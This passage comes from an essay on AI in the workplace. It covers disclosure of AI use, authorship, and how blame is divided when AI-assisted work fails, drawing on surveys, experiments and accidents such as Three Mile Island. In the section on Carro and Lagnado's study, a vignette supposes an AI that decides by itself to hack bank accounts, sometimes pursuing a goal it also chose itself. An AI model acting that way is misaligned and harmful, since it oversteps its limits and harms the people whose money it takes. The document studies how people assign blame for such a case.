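AI can also remove hidden work, such as answering colleagues' questions. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Half said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues, but more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks.

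In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI makes people less likely to ask a colleague for help. Each of 248 US knowledge workers read ten short scenarios about a task, some done with AI and some without. After each scenario, they rated on a five-point scale how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. Ratings averaged 0.24 points lower for tasks done with AI.

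The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41) and also clear for getting feedback (0.26). For seeking reassurance or looking up information, it was small enough to be due to chance. Whether the AI helped with the task or did all of it made no detectable difference. Average ratings for the different tasks were between about 3.6 and 4, so most people still leaned towards asking. The ratings also measured only intentions about imaginary colleagues, and they came from people who already used AI several times a week and didn't distrust it.

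Whether asking fewer questions to colleagues is a loss depends on the question. If the warehouse analyst asks an assistant what a clause in the lease means, she saves the company's lawyer five minutes. But if she had asked a colleague in facilities to look over the memo, he might have said that the warehouse seemed surprisingly cheap. Colleagues often point out things that people didn't know to ask about, which may be why the fall in brainstorming matters more than the other declines.

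Field experiments have found that AI saves work when one person can finish a job alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues had 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. With AI, commercial staff also proposed more technical ideas and technical staff proposed more commercial ones, so they depended less on each other's expertise. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave an AI tool to a random half of about 7,000 workers at many firms. Those who used it spent less time on email, which they could cut on their own, but not significantly less in meetings, which others had to agree to shorten.

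One of the agencies that Clarke and Joffe studied saved even more by using AI in place of voice actors. It produces announcements for large retail stores, and it used to need an actor for each one. It now does about half of its work with AI replicas of the stores' familiar voices, and an announcement that took 14 to 21 days takes two or three. Presumably much of the earlier time went on booking, waiting and approving, and the agency no longer needs that coordination or pays the actor's fee. Staff still check that each announcement sounds like the brand, but the check is quick because they know the voice and the format.

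The supplier report is harder because six people have to judge it without knowing how it was produced. One remedy is to let colleagues see the conversation with the AI. In Chow and colleagues' experiment, people were 0.31 points more willing to ask for help when their AI chat was in a workspace the whole team could see than when it was private. Some said they wouldn't have to explain the problem from scratch, and that colleagues could see they had already tried.

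However, this can move the work to the colleague. Tagging her in a long chat takes a second, but she then has to read all of it to find out what the problem is. Chow and colleagues warn that this may become another kind of workslop, and suggest that the software summarise the chat and help the person asking to write a clear request. The person asking could also write two sentences herself, which would take a few minutes and save her colleague most of the reading.

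## Disclosure, authorship and what colleagues expect of one another

How readers treat a statement depends on whose judgement is behind it. The six colleagues who read the supplier report could check a doubtful delivery time on a website, but not whether the operations manager had thought about it. If he had, a colleague could ask why he believed the supplier, and his answer might settle the matter. If the assistant had supplied the figure and he hadn't noticed, he would have no reason to give, and the colleague would want to check the figures around it too.

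Over the years, colleagues usually learn without asking who is careful with prices, who is optimistic about deadlines and who phones the supplier before writing, and they read each person's documents accordingly. That knowledge is less useful when they can't tell how much of a document its sender thought through.

### Making sense to other people

In the 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where her colleagues were trying to build machines that could hold a conversation. In *Talk with Machines, Redux*, a talk she first gave in 1986, Suchman (2021) describes the designers' aim as a machine that behaves in "accountably rational" ways, meaning ways that are reasonable or intelligible to others and that respond to what others do. This kind of accountability is more everyday than Bovens's and involves no committee or penalties. For example, someone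 who sees that a colleague is puzzled by what they did explains it.

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, her 1985 study of people and machines, Suchman argues that people work out the meaning of an action together. They never know for certain what someone else intends, but they have ways to notice and correct misunderstandings. A lecturer who sees the class frowning, for example, explains the point again.

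To find out whether a machine could do this, she filmed pairs of first-time users working with a photocopier that had a built-in "expert" system. Because they talked to each other, she could hear what they thought they were doing. The copier detected only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button or taking paper out of a tray, and matched those to a plan for the job. It could not detect their conversation, which revealed their confusion.

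Someone who receives a finished report by email is in a similar position to the copier, since she gets the result without the discussion behind it. This was true long before AI, but the sender could usually explain the rest if she called him.

Readers may not realise that anything is missing. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and he answered at random. The students found advice in the answers. When two answers conflicted, some decided that the counsellor had learned more in between and changed his mind. A colleague may likewise read a paragraph on delivery times as the operations manager's considered opinion when the assistant included it and he left it in.

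### When nobody saw the contribution

Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, apply Suchman's idea to teams that use AI agents. Their paper proposes a workshop for the October 2026 conference on computer-supported cooperative work, so it makes an argument and presents no new data. They start from the *witnessed contribution*, their term for one that others can attribute to someone, dispute and ask about because it came up in front of them.

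Suppose a buyer says in a meeting that the firm should drop its third supplier after two late deliveries. A colleague objects that the second was the courier's fault, and the buyer explains why she still wants to drop the supplier. A month later, the others remember that this was her view and that she had reasons for it. Now suppose the buyer and her colleague each type their notes into an AI agent instead, and it reconciles them into one recommendation to drop the supplier "subject to review". Neither of them said that, and they never had to respond to each other.

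Imteyaz and colleagues use the term *contribution dissolution* for the blurring of who contributed what and who can answer for it. It begins when someone prompts, reviews and accepts a text that she might not be able to defend. It spreads to the team because colleagues don't know whether her reply to a challenge will be her own position or the result of another prompt. Even asking an AI to "clean up" shared notes can rearrange an argument so that someone else gets credit for its main idea.

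The usual remedies are statements about AI use, watermarks and provenance records, which log which person or system produced or changed each part of a piece of work. They rest on the assumption that the evidence exists and only has to be disclosed. Imteyaz and colleagues think that in many cases nobody ever produced it. For the workshop they planned to give groups a finished report, its drafts and a log of every exchange with the AI. The groups would have to say who thought of the central framing, whose position won a disagreement, which contributions survived the AI's rewriting, and who should answer for the main claim if it proved wrong. The organisers predicted that the log would not answer any of these questions. Because they were also going to write the log, the exercise could illustrate their argument but not test it.

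A saved chat would often show whether a framing came from the person or the agent, so the claim that a log can't show this goes too far. The chat would show whether the operations manager typed "make the case for the second supplier" or asked for a comparison and the assistant picked one. It can't show whether he had a good reason to agree, or what he would have said to an objection that nobody made. Minutes of an ordinary meeting leave such gaps too, though the people who were there can often fill them.

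### What people remember a week later

Asking the sender can replace a log of AI use only if the sender remembers what came from AI. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of memory in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people in the US and UK for five ideas on each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For half the problems, participants took their ideas from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, using the chatbot for half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether the idea, and then the wording, was their own or came from working with AI.

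| Where the idea came from | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Participant with AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |
| AI | Participant with AI | 79.3% |

People who had written up the chatbot's idea in their own words claimed the idea as theirs in 62% of cases, so they did worse than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. They saw only the sentence during the test, and may have assumed that if the wording was theirs, the idea was too. They also overestimated their accuracy, by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

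The ideas in the study were only about three words long, and participants had no stake in them. An operations manager who has dealt with a supplier for years would probably remember whether dropping it was his own idea. But participants answered questions about work from a week earlier, while a journal or a court may ask months later which parts of a document came from AI.

Imteyaz and colleagues cite this study as a reason to doubt documentation, but it seems a better argument for keeping records. Although the participants had forgotten where the ideas came from, the experiment's software had stored the source of every one, which is how Zindulka and colleagues could mark the answers. A log can make up for forgetting, though it can't supply reasons a person never had.

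### Where a label is enough

Logs and labels work best when the person's part and the AI's part stay separate. Imteyaz and colleagues give the examples of an agent checking grammar or reformatting a document. In such cases, a label like "I wrote this and AI corrected the spelling" gives a reader nearly all the information she needs.

Their own acknowledgements show how quickly this gets harder. They state that they did all the planning without AI and used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language, "streamline the structure" and ensure clarity. Changing the structure of an argument is close to the kind of clean-up they warn about, so readers have to trust that no ideas changed in the process. It seems reasonable to trust nine named researchers on that, but the trust comes from knowing whom to ask, and the label adds only a little to it.

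Even a perfect record of what an AI contributed doesn't settle every question about responsibility. Camargo's research note *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) is built on an invented case in which a language model adds a division by zero to an enrolment program. The developer skims the change and approves it, the program fails, and a student can't enrol. The record proves that the model produced the faulty line, but not who should have caught the fault, who owed the student a working service or who has to restore it now. Camargo argues that to answer those questions, an investigator must find a contribution, a duty that applied to it, and evidence connecting the two.

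Programmers seem to separate authorship from responsibility. Camargo summarises a study of 30 people by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, in which participants felt less ownership of code as the AI did more of the work, but remained about as willing to answer for it once it was in use. A team can therefore ask someone to answer for work without pretending that she wrote it, just as managers answer for memos they sign but didn't write.

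### What recipients want from senders

In a Microsoft study of co-workers, Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 employees and surveyed 1,534 about what they expect when a colleague uses AI on work they receive. Survey respondents could describe good and bad practice in their own words. The researchers sorted 991 usable answers, many of which made several points.

| What the answers said | Share of the 991 answers |
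|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain it and answer for it | 21.8% |
| Don't leave the reader to do the checking or cutting | 18.9% |
| Challenge the AI's output instead of just accepting it | 16.6% |
| Say that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| Say what you checked | 4.8% |
| No special disclosure needed, or people should be using AI anyway | 5.0% |

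Because the question was open, these figures show only what respondents thought to mention. The 88% who didn't mention disclosure may well want it, and only 5% argued against it. But respondents evidently think of checking first, and a label doesn't replace checking. One respondent hated emails marked "please verify for accuracy" because the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME!" People made the same complaint in the workslop surveys, though respondents here were also describing what a good colleague does.

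Several respondents raised whether senders could answer questions about what they shared. One wrote, "If you don't understand it, don't share it." Another objected to colleagues who, when asked about their work, say that the AI generated it. A third described a co-worker who had AI summarise a document and then asked its author whether the summary was right. Unlike Suchman's lecturer, who can respond to a frown because she knows what she meant, these senders couldn't explain what they had sent.

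When readers can't ask whether a person has looked at a text, some search it for signs. They take stock phrases and long dashes as evidence of neglect, which is a poor test because a careful person may like dashes and they are easy to delete without checking anything else. Some respondents also distrusted polished writing, since a confident tone can hide that nobody checked the details.

The survey also helps explain the disagreement over whether AI should own outcomes. Half the sample rated qualities in an AI co-worker, and some gave low marks to qualities in a group that included taking ownership and sharing credit. In 59% of their explanations for this group, they said accountability had to stay with people. This suggests that many gave low marks because they thought ownership belonged to people, not because they thought it unimportant.

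All of this comes from one company, which sells AI tools and wants its staff to use them. One respondent admitted to dumping their work into an AI tool like everyone else, "because they tell me to". Only 10.7% of invited employees responded to the survey, and someone who has just received a bad AI draft has more reason than most to write about it. Nobody checked whether the respondents read their own AI drafts before sending them.

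Choudhuri and colleagues suggest attaching a short summary to AI-supported work. It would cover who is accountable, what the AI contributed, who checked what, what remains unresolved and what the recipient should do. The AI could draft the summary and the sender could confirm it. The confirmation is a weak point, because a busy sender can sign off on the summary without reading it.

### The price of saying so

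A sender who discloses AI use also takes a risk. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which people trusted colleagues less after such a disclosure, and other research in which people considered AI users less competent. They also cite a study in which freelancers didn't disclose AI use because they assumed clients could spot it, although the clients wanted to be told.

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, measured disapproval of AI use by letting people spend money to act on it. Participants first counted emojis in five grids, earning 20p for each correct count, and most could click a button to see an AI system's answer. Then 491 other people, a representative UK sample, learned how many times someone had used the button and could spend up to 40p to destroy some of that person's £1 bonus, with each penny removing 5p. Nobody received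 the destroyed money, and everyone they judged had got all five counts right.

| Tasks done with AI | Share of bonus destroyed when the software recorded the use | Share destroyed when the person reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

People who had no access to AI lost about 10%, so some participants destroyed money whatever the other person had done. Half the participants took 20% or less from someone who had relied on AI throughout, but a harsher minority pulled the average up to 36%. Regular AI users increased their punishment less steeply as reliance grew.

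In the second column of figures, someone who used AI on all five tasks and said so lost 32p on average, while someone who claimed not to have used it lost 12p. A heavy user would save about 21p by lying. If a caught liar lost only the 36p that people took for recorded use, she would still gain by lying unless her chance of being caught was above about 86%. People would probably punish a liar more than an open user, but the experiment didn't test that.

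Niszczota and Grützner emphasise a different but weaker result, that people who say they used no AI meet suspicion. People who claimed not to have used AI lost less than two percentage points more than people whose non-use was recorded. The difference is statistically significant in a model that fits a trend across all levels of use, but those who claimed non-use didn't lose significantly more than people who had no AI to use.

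The task also made punishment more likely. Counting emojis has no value except as effort, so someone who lets AI do it has skipped the only thing the bonus rewarded, whereas someone waiting for a supplier report mostly wants it to be right. Participants made 13 of these decisions in a row, which made AI use hard to ignore, and the people they judged couldn't keep quiet about using AI, though most people at work can.

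### Who gets told

People often keep quiet about using AI, but they are selective about it. Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, which the AI company Anthropic conducted with its own chatbot. They looked for five things that colleagues normally infer from someone's work and that AI can conceal.

| What colleagues can no longer tell | Share of interviews where it came up |
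|---|---|
| Whether the words sound like the sender (voice) | 61.8% |
| Whether the sender can stand behind the content (provenance) | 45.1% |
| How much effort went into it (investment) | 38.1% |
| Whether the sender was unsure (vulnerability) | 30.4% |
| Whether the sender was paying attention (attention) | 9.4% |

Workers often tried to protect voice and provenance. Van Nuenen and colleagues counted 344 cases of workers resisting concealment of these, for example by rewriting a draft in their own style or checking its citations, and 464 of workers allowing it. For effort, uncertainty and attention, they counted only 50 cases of resistance and 822 of workers allowing concealment. They think the difference is partly because readers can notice a strange voice or a false citation, but can't tell from a finished memo that its author hesitated or spent only ten minutes on it.

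People who hide their uncertainty can miss out on help. A medical student asked an AI tool the questions they were too nervous to ask a senior doctor, and used it to check their assessments before presenting them. The student may well have got good answers, but the senior doctor, whose job includes noticing what students don't know, had less chance to spot the gaps.

The owner of a small handyman business realised that a graphic designer was just using AI. Instead of raising it with her, the owner began wording requests as if typing them into the AI, and wondered about skipping "the middleman". If the owner stops hiring her, the designer may never learn why. She also had no chance to say what she contributed, which might have been a lot or nothing.

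Whether people hide their AI use often depends on who would find out. One software developer said that the programmers shared their AI tools openly with each other but hid them completely from management. The developer had finished a day's investigation in 16 minutes, did not tell management, and took a long weekend. Stigma had little to do with this secrecy, since telling management would have meant losing the day off.

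These accounts come from people on paid online platforms talking to a chatbot, which may have made them franker than they would be with a boss. Nobody observed them at work. A language model did most of the coding. When two people coded 50 of the interviews by hand, their coding matched the model's well overall but poorly on provenance, the only category in which resistance was more common than concealment. The category of concealed uncertainty is also very broad, since someone who turns to AI when stuck may be hiding ignorance from colleagues or just looking something up.

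Even so, the interviews give good reason to avoid a blanket rule that everyone must declare AI use. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that people would comply but still conceal what matters, and that employers should decide which parts of the work a person must do, which of those parts other people must be able to inspect, and who is entitled to know. In an office where half the staff use AI daily, readers of the supplier report would learn very little from a ticked box, and the developer's managers wouldn't have learned about the 16 minutes from one.

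The operations manager could help his six readers more by writing "AI drafted this; I checked the prices against the quotes but not the delivery times." They would know which figures to check and what to ask him about. The note would also show that he had put in some work, which might reduce the penalty for using AI, although neither the money-burning experiment nor the interviews tested such a note.

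## Who gets blamed when AI-assisted work fails

Suppose one of those unchecked delivery times is wrong, the firm relies on it, and its shops run out of stock. A colleague may think the operations manager gave fair warning in his note, and that whoever placed the order should have phoned the supplier. His director may read the same note as an admission that he skipped a check.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the operator.

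### A reactor and an airliner

On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off one of the plant's two cooling circuits while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and backup pumps started. But the backup water couldn't get through, because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier. Then a relief valve opened to let out pressure and jammed open, and the water around the core drained away.

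The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level around the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. With alarms going off, they concluded that the system had too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of it melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The Associated Press opened a story by reporting that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one because they couldn't tell what was happening in the reactor, and mentioned only at the end that control rooms are often badly designed. The president's commission on the accident found systemic problems and recommended better control rooms, but it also wrote that "except for human failures"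 this would have been a minor incident.

Elish accepts that the operators made real mistakes but objects that the coverage stopped there. The clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. They had also told staff to take shortcuts when testing the valves. The designers had left out the gauge, and the regulators had paid little attention to valve maintenance. All these people shaped what the operators could see and do that morning.

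Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand. They made a series of errors, the aircraft stalled, and they never recovered it. Air France already knew about the faulty sensors and was replacing them on its other aircraft, but most of the blame went to the pilots.

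On older aircraft, pilots moved the controls through a direct mechanical link, but on an Airbus they give instructions to a computer, which moves the controls. The automation had been doing most of the flying, and it returned control to the crew when flying was hardest, much as Bainbridge had warned could happen in process plants. The crew were still responsible for the flight, even though most of the control had moved to the computer.

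Elish says an operator can become a crumple zone by accident. Some people still benefit when that happens. In a 1999 television documentary, a journalist said the Three Mile Island plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. If that is the whole story, the design was fine and the remedy is better operators, so nobody needs to ask about the gauge or the postponed repair. Similarly, in an office, saying the analyst "should have checked" the rent can keep people from asking why she had five minutes for each memo.

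The two accidents show that this can happen, and the news coverage is good evidence of how. They can't show how often it happens, because a collection of crumple-zone cases leaves out accidents for which the company took the blame. For example, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, some commentators first blamed the pilots, but Boeing ended up with most of the blame because its software had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

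A single case also can't show whether reporters focused on the operators because they were human, because they acted last, or because they really did switch off the pumps. And calling the blame misplaced requires some idea of how much the operators deserved, which the news coverage can't supply. Experiments can at least test the possible reasons for blame one at a time.

### The person who receives the handoff

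*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, by the legal scholar Joseph Avery, describes two sets of experiments with people eligible for jury service in the US. One involved a semi-autonomous car that handed control to a person before an accident. The other involved an algorithm that contributed to a racially biased bail decision.

In both, participants put most of the fault on the human who took over, and less on the machine, its developers or the company responsible for it. Avery calls this *fumble bias*. Participants showed it even when the human was in such a bad position that probably nobody could have met the legal standard of care. The result was the same whether the question was about blame, cause, legal liability or moral failure.

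When one person handed control to another person, participants split the fault equally between them. So being the last in control doesn't by itself explain why someone gets most of the blame. It also seems to matter that the other party is a machine. The more participants saw a party as capable of acting morally, the more fault they gave it, so a person working with a machine may get the share of blame that would have gone to a human colleague. This is a correlation, though, and people who have already decided that someone is at fault may be more likely to see them as a moral actor.

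By contrast, the managers in the experiment on AI labels claimed hardly any more accountability when an AI tool had drafted their documents than when a human had. But they were judging themselves, whereas Avery's participants were judging a stranger.

In a final study, Avery found that teaching participants about handoffs might reduce the bias somewhat, though more research is needed. Without such instruction, technology companies may have an advantage in the first lawsuits of this kind. However, a driver may have only seconds to take over from a car, and jurors might reasonably expect more from a reviewer who had hours to check an AI's work.

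### A radiologist who disagrees with the AI

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,334 US adults read about an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions, the radiologist had worked without AI. In others, an AI system had also missed the abnormality, or had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed.

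In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had flagged it. The drop from 56% to 50% is small enough to be chance. For lung cancer, the corresponding shares were about 65%, 64% and 79%. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist little or no protection, while disagreeing with a correct one made people considerably more likely to side with the patient.

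The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Without AI, a juror can suppose that the bleed was hard to see, but the AI's flag is evidence that it could have been found. In some versions, participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. This helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, presumably because dismissing an alarm looks more sensible if many alarms are false. A hospital that records every flag but not the false alarms therefore keeps evidence against its doctors without the error rate that could help defend them.

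All these lawsuits were about missed disease, so the study can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for an unnecessary procedure. If jurors are more forgiving of that mistake, the legally safe course is to accept nearly every flag. This could be another reason the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's hospital study rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time, though they weren't asked why.

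### When the AI chooses how to do it

In these cases a human had a last chance to prevent the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and no human has a last chance to stop it. About 160 people in the UK and US each read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

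| Average rating | User told the AI to make money by hacking | User asked for money, AI chose hacking | AI chose both the goal and the hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame for the user | 87 | 50 | 49 |
| Blame for the AI | 47 | 74 | 73 |
| User's causal role | 82 | 51 | 48 |
| AI's causal role | 62 | 80 | 78 |

When the user specified the crime, participants blamed the user most, even though the AI did the hacking. People can evidently blame someone other than whoever acted last if that party was only following instructions. When the AI chose the method, participants put most of the blame on it, the opposite of what happened to Avery's machines.

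Innocent users got more blame than one might expect. Someone who only asked the AI to make money got 50 points of blame, and someone whose AI chose its own goal got 49. Perhaps participants think anyone who starts such a system bears some responsibility. Ratings also varied widely. In an earlier study of the middle version, with 50 people, the user's average blame was 45 and the standard deviation was 35, so some participants must have given the user very little blame and others a great deal.

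Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had made the same decision or performed the same action. This agrees with Avery's finding that people blame machines heavily for doing something outrageous on their own, but blame a human more than a machine in an equivalent role.

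When the story also included the developer, participants gave the developer a large causal role, and the user's rating fell but the AI's didn't. This supports Elish's argument, based on newspaper coverage, that operators get blamed partly because the people behind the system aren't visible. It also implies that a firm's incident report can shift blame towards an employee by leaving out whoever configured the software, even if everything it says about her is true.

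An AI that chooses to hack a bank has plainly gone off course, whereas one that gets a rent figure wrong by writing "quarter" for "month" has made an ordinary mistake that a reader might have caught. In most offices, the AI's output also goes through a person before it can cause harm, so an approver's position is closer to that of the driver in Avery's experiment than to that of the user here.

### What workers and managers say

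Workers asked about their own kind of workplace blame people higher up. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports on a September 2026 survey by the safety-equipment supplier TRADESAFE of 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. In one version a person had written the procedure, in another AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, and in the third AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it.

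When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28% of respondents blamed company leadership, 28% blamed the safety department and 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. In total, 56% blamed leadership or the safety department, compared with 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft. If each version went to a third of the respondents, about 170 people, the gap between 56% and 49% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 56% and 39% probably isn't.

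According to the article's summary line, workers blame leaders and safety teams, "not employees". This is a little misleading, because safety staff are employees too. Half of the 56% went to colleagues whose job is to get such documents right. The review also reduced the blame on leadership and the safety department by 17 points, some of which presumably shifted to whoever did the review.

Leaders and safety professionals disagree about whether anyone reviews AI-drafted safety documents. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviews them, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. These people don't all work for the same firms, and leaders may know of checks that others never see. But if the safety professionals are right, a leader could sincerely ask after an accident why the reviewer missed a mistake in a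 document that nobody had reviewed.

Of those surveyed, 36% had seen an AI-generated safety document with an error such as a missing hazard step, and 3% reported a serious injury linked to one. Only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable. TRADESAFE's vice president, Herbert Post, wants a named person to sign each procedure and answer for it. That would stop people from blaming the AI, but it would also settle in advance who takes the blame, which is fair only if the signer has the time to check the procedure and the power to stop it.

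Business leaders are more willing to blame the employee. Tech.co's *Business Leaders Can't Agree on Who's to Blame for AI Mistakes* describes an informal poll that asked 69 of them who is to blame when an employee uses an AI tool with a manager's permission and it results in a consequential error. About 32% blamed the employee alone and 33% blamed the employee and the manager together, so roughly two thirds gave the employee at least some of the blame. The poll didn't include the company's leadership as a possible answer.

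*Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers in a Wharton study disagreed over who is at fault when AI fails, and said it was unclear who should answer as companies give the systems more autonomy. An annual survey of 1,416 leaders and employees at large US companies found that 67% use AI agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17% let them act autonomously (Wharton and GBK Collective, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026). This may partly explain the disagreement, since for most of these companies the failure of an autonomous agent is still hypothetical and nobody has had to decide who is at fault.

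The same survey found that 78% of leaders think employees get adequate AI training, but only 56% of junior and mid-level employees agree. A manager who thinks everyone was trained will probably put an error down to carelessness, while an employee who had no training will blame the company.

In other surveys, many people named no one. Startups Magazine reports that in a survey by the software company Asana, 20% of workers would hold the end user responsible for an AI agent's mistake, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said nobody or didn't know. Answering "I don't know" is weaker evidence of a gap in responsibility than answering "nobody", since a worker may never have asked. In a survey of 1,505 senior finance executives by the tax-software firm Avalara, 23% said that no one would be responsible for an AI mishap or that responsibility would be unclear, according to WICPA's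 *92% of CFOs, finance executives feel pressure to show ROI from AI* (2026). *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) describes studies whose answers included the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

### What attracts the blame

The last person to work on something risks being blamed for its failure mainly when only machines worked on it before them. Avery's participants split the fault evenly between two people, and the user who ordered the hacking couldn't pass the blame on to the AI that carried it out. In the memo case, the manager is therefore in a better position than his signature suggests, because he can blame the analyst, who can blame only the AI assistant.

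Blame also falls on people whose power is visible to outsiders. The operators at Three Mile Island used a switch, and the radiologist dismissed a flag on the screen. The limits on a person's power, such as a long queue or a missing gauge, are much harder to see afterwards. The accountability-authority asymmetry turns into blame because investigators can see from the record that a reviewer could have refused, but not that she had no time to find a reason. The American bankers who relayed loan refusals were better off in this respect, because they had so little power over the decision that their employer could hardly accuse them of misusing it.

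Seniority can expose people to blame or help them avoid it. Workers blame leaders because leaders chose the tool and decided how much checking to pay for. But after an accident, senior people often decide what the public hears. Early coverage of Three Mile Island, for example, relied on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the regulator. Senior staff can also be crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over. CIO Dive describes chief information officers who are accountable for AI errors but see only the results, and it relays advice that they demand more from vendors who can't show what their models are doing.

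Who is judging probably matters too. A juror sees one accident, one defendant and whatever evidence the lawyers produce. A colleague knows how long the queue was and may be next in the job. An employer has the most information but also has something to lose, because whoever approved a faulty process has to explain it. This fits the studies, in which mock jurors blamed the operator, workers blamed leadership and business leaders often blamed the employee. But the studies used different accidents and different answer choices, which may explain why the results differ. Giving all three groups the same accident would be a much better test.

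### When the reviewer deserves it

Sometimes the person supervising an AI system really is at fault when it fails. Elish and Avery both begin with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Federal investigators concluded that the driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Having a safety driver would serve little purpose if the driver could never be blamed for failing to watch.

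The same investigators also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a car drive itself. The Tech.co poll made respondents pick one answer, which makes blame look like a fixed amount to divide. Carro and Lagnado instead gave each party its own scale, and their participants blamed both the user and the AI.

One way to judge how much blame a reviewer deserves is to ask whether most competent people would have caught the error with the same information and workload. If so, the reviewer probably deserves much of it. If most would have missed it, replacing her won't prevent the next error. The analyst would probably deserve much of the blame if she had the lease on her desk and a quiet afternoon, but perhaps not if she was working at her usual pace.

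A 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio comes close to a real comparison for Three Mile Island. The plant had a reactor from the same manufacturer, the same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. Their reactor was running at low power, and they worked out the problem in time. An engineer at the manufacturer then pressed for clearer instructions, but the warning didn't reach the operators in Pennsylvania. When a second crew makes the same mistake with similar equipment, the equipment and the instructions deserve more of the attention.

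The president's commission was right that the accident would have been minor without the human failures. It would also have been minor if the relief valve had closed, or if the control room had shown that it was open. Any of these would have prevented the meltdown, so the fact that the operators could have prevented it doesn't show that they deserve more blame than the people responsible for the valve or the gauges.

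Employers can plant errors in the work under review and compare how many each reviewer catches. If reviewers on a team catch 90% under their normal workload, one who receives 40 faulty changes in a year will miss about four, even if she is as careful as anyone, so a single miss is very weak evidence that she was careless. If she catches 30% while her colleagues catch 90%, the employer has good reason to hold her responsible, but if the whole team catches 30%, it has good reason to look at the workload.

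## Is anyone responsible? The debate over responsibility gaps

An investigation into the warehouse memo could find that everyone had an excuse. The analyst had five minutes for each memo. Her manager trusted her because her figures had been right for years. The boss who set the pace had seen test results in which the assistant almost never misread a lease, and the vendor had run those tests honestly. If all these excuses are valid, nobody deserves the blame for the firm's $300,000 loss. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether such cases happen and whether AI makes them common.

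### The lift that learned

The debate began with Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from how people normally assign responsibility for machines. Whoever switches on a machine accepts responsibility for the behaviour described in its manual, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

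Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts learn the building's traffic by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and the company loses money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had been adjusting themselves since installation. Better engineering wouldn't have ruled it out either, since a system that learns this way has to make mistakes.

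The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
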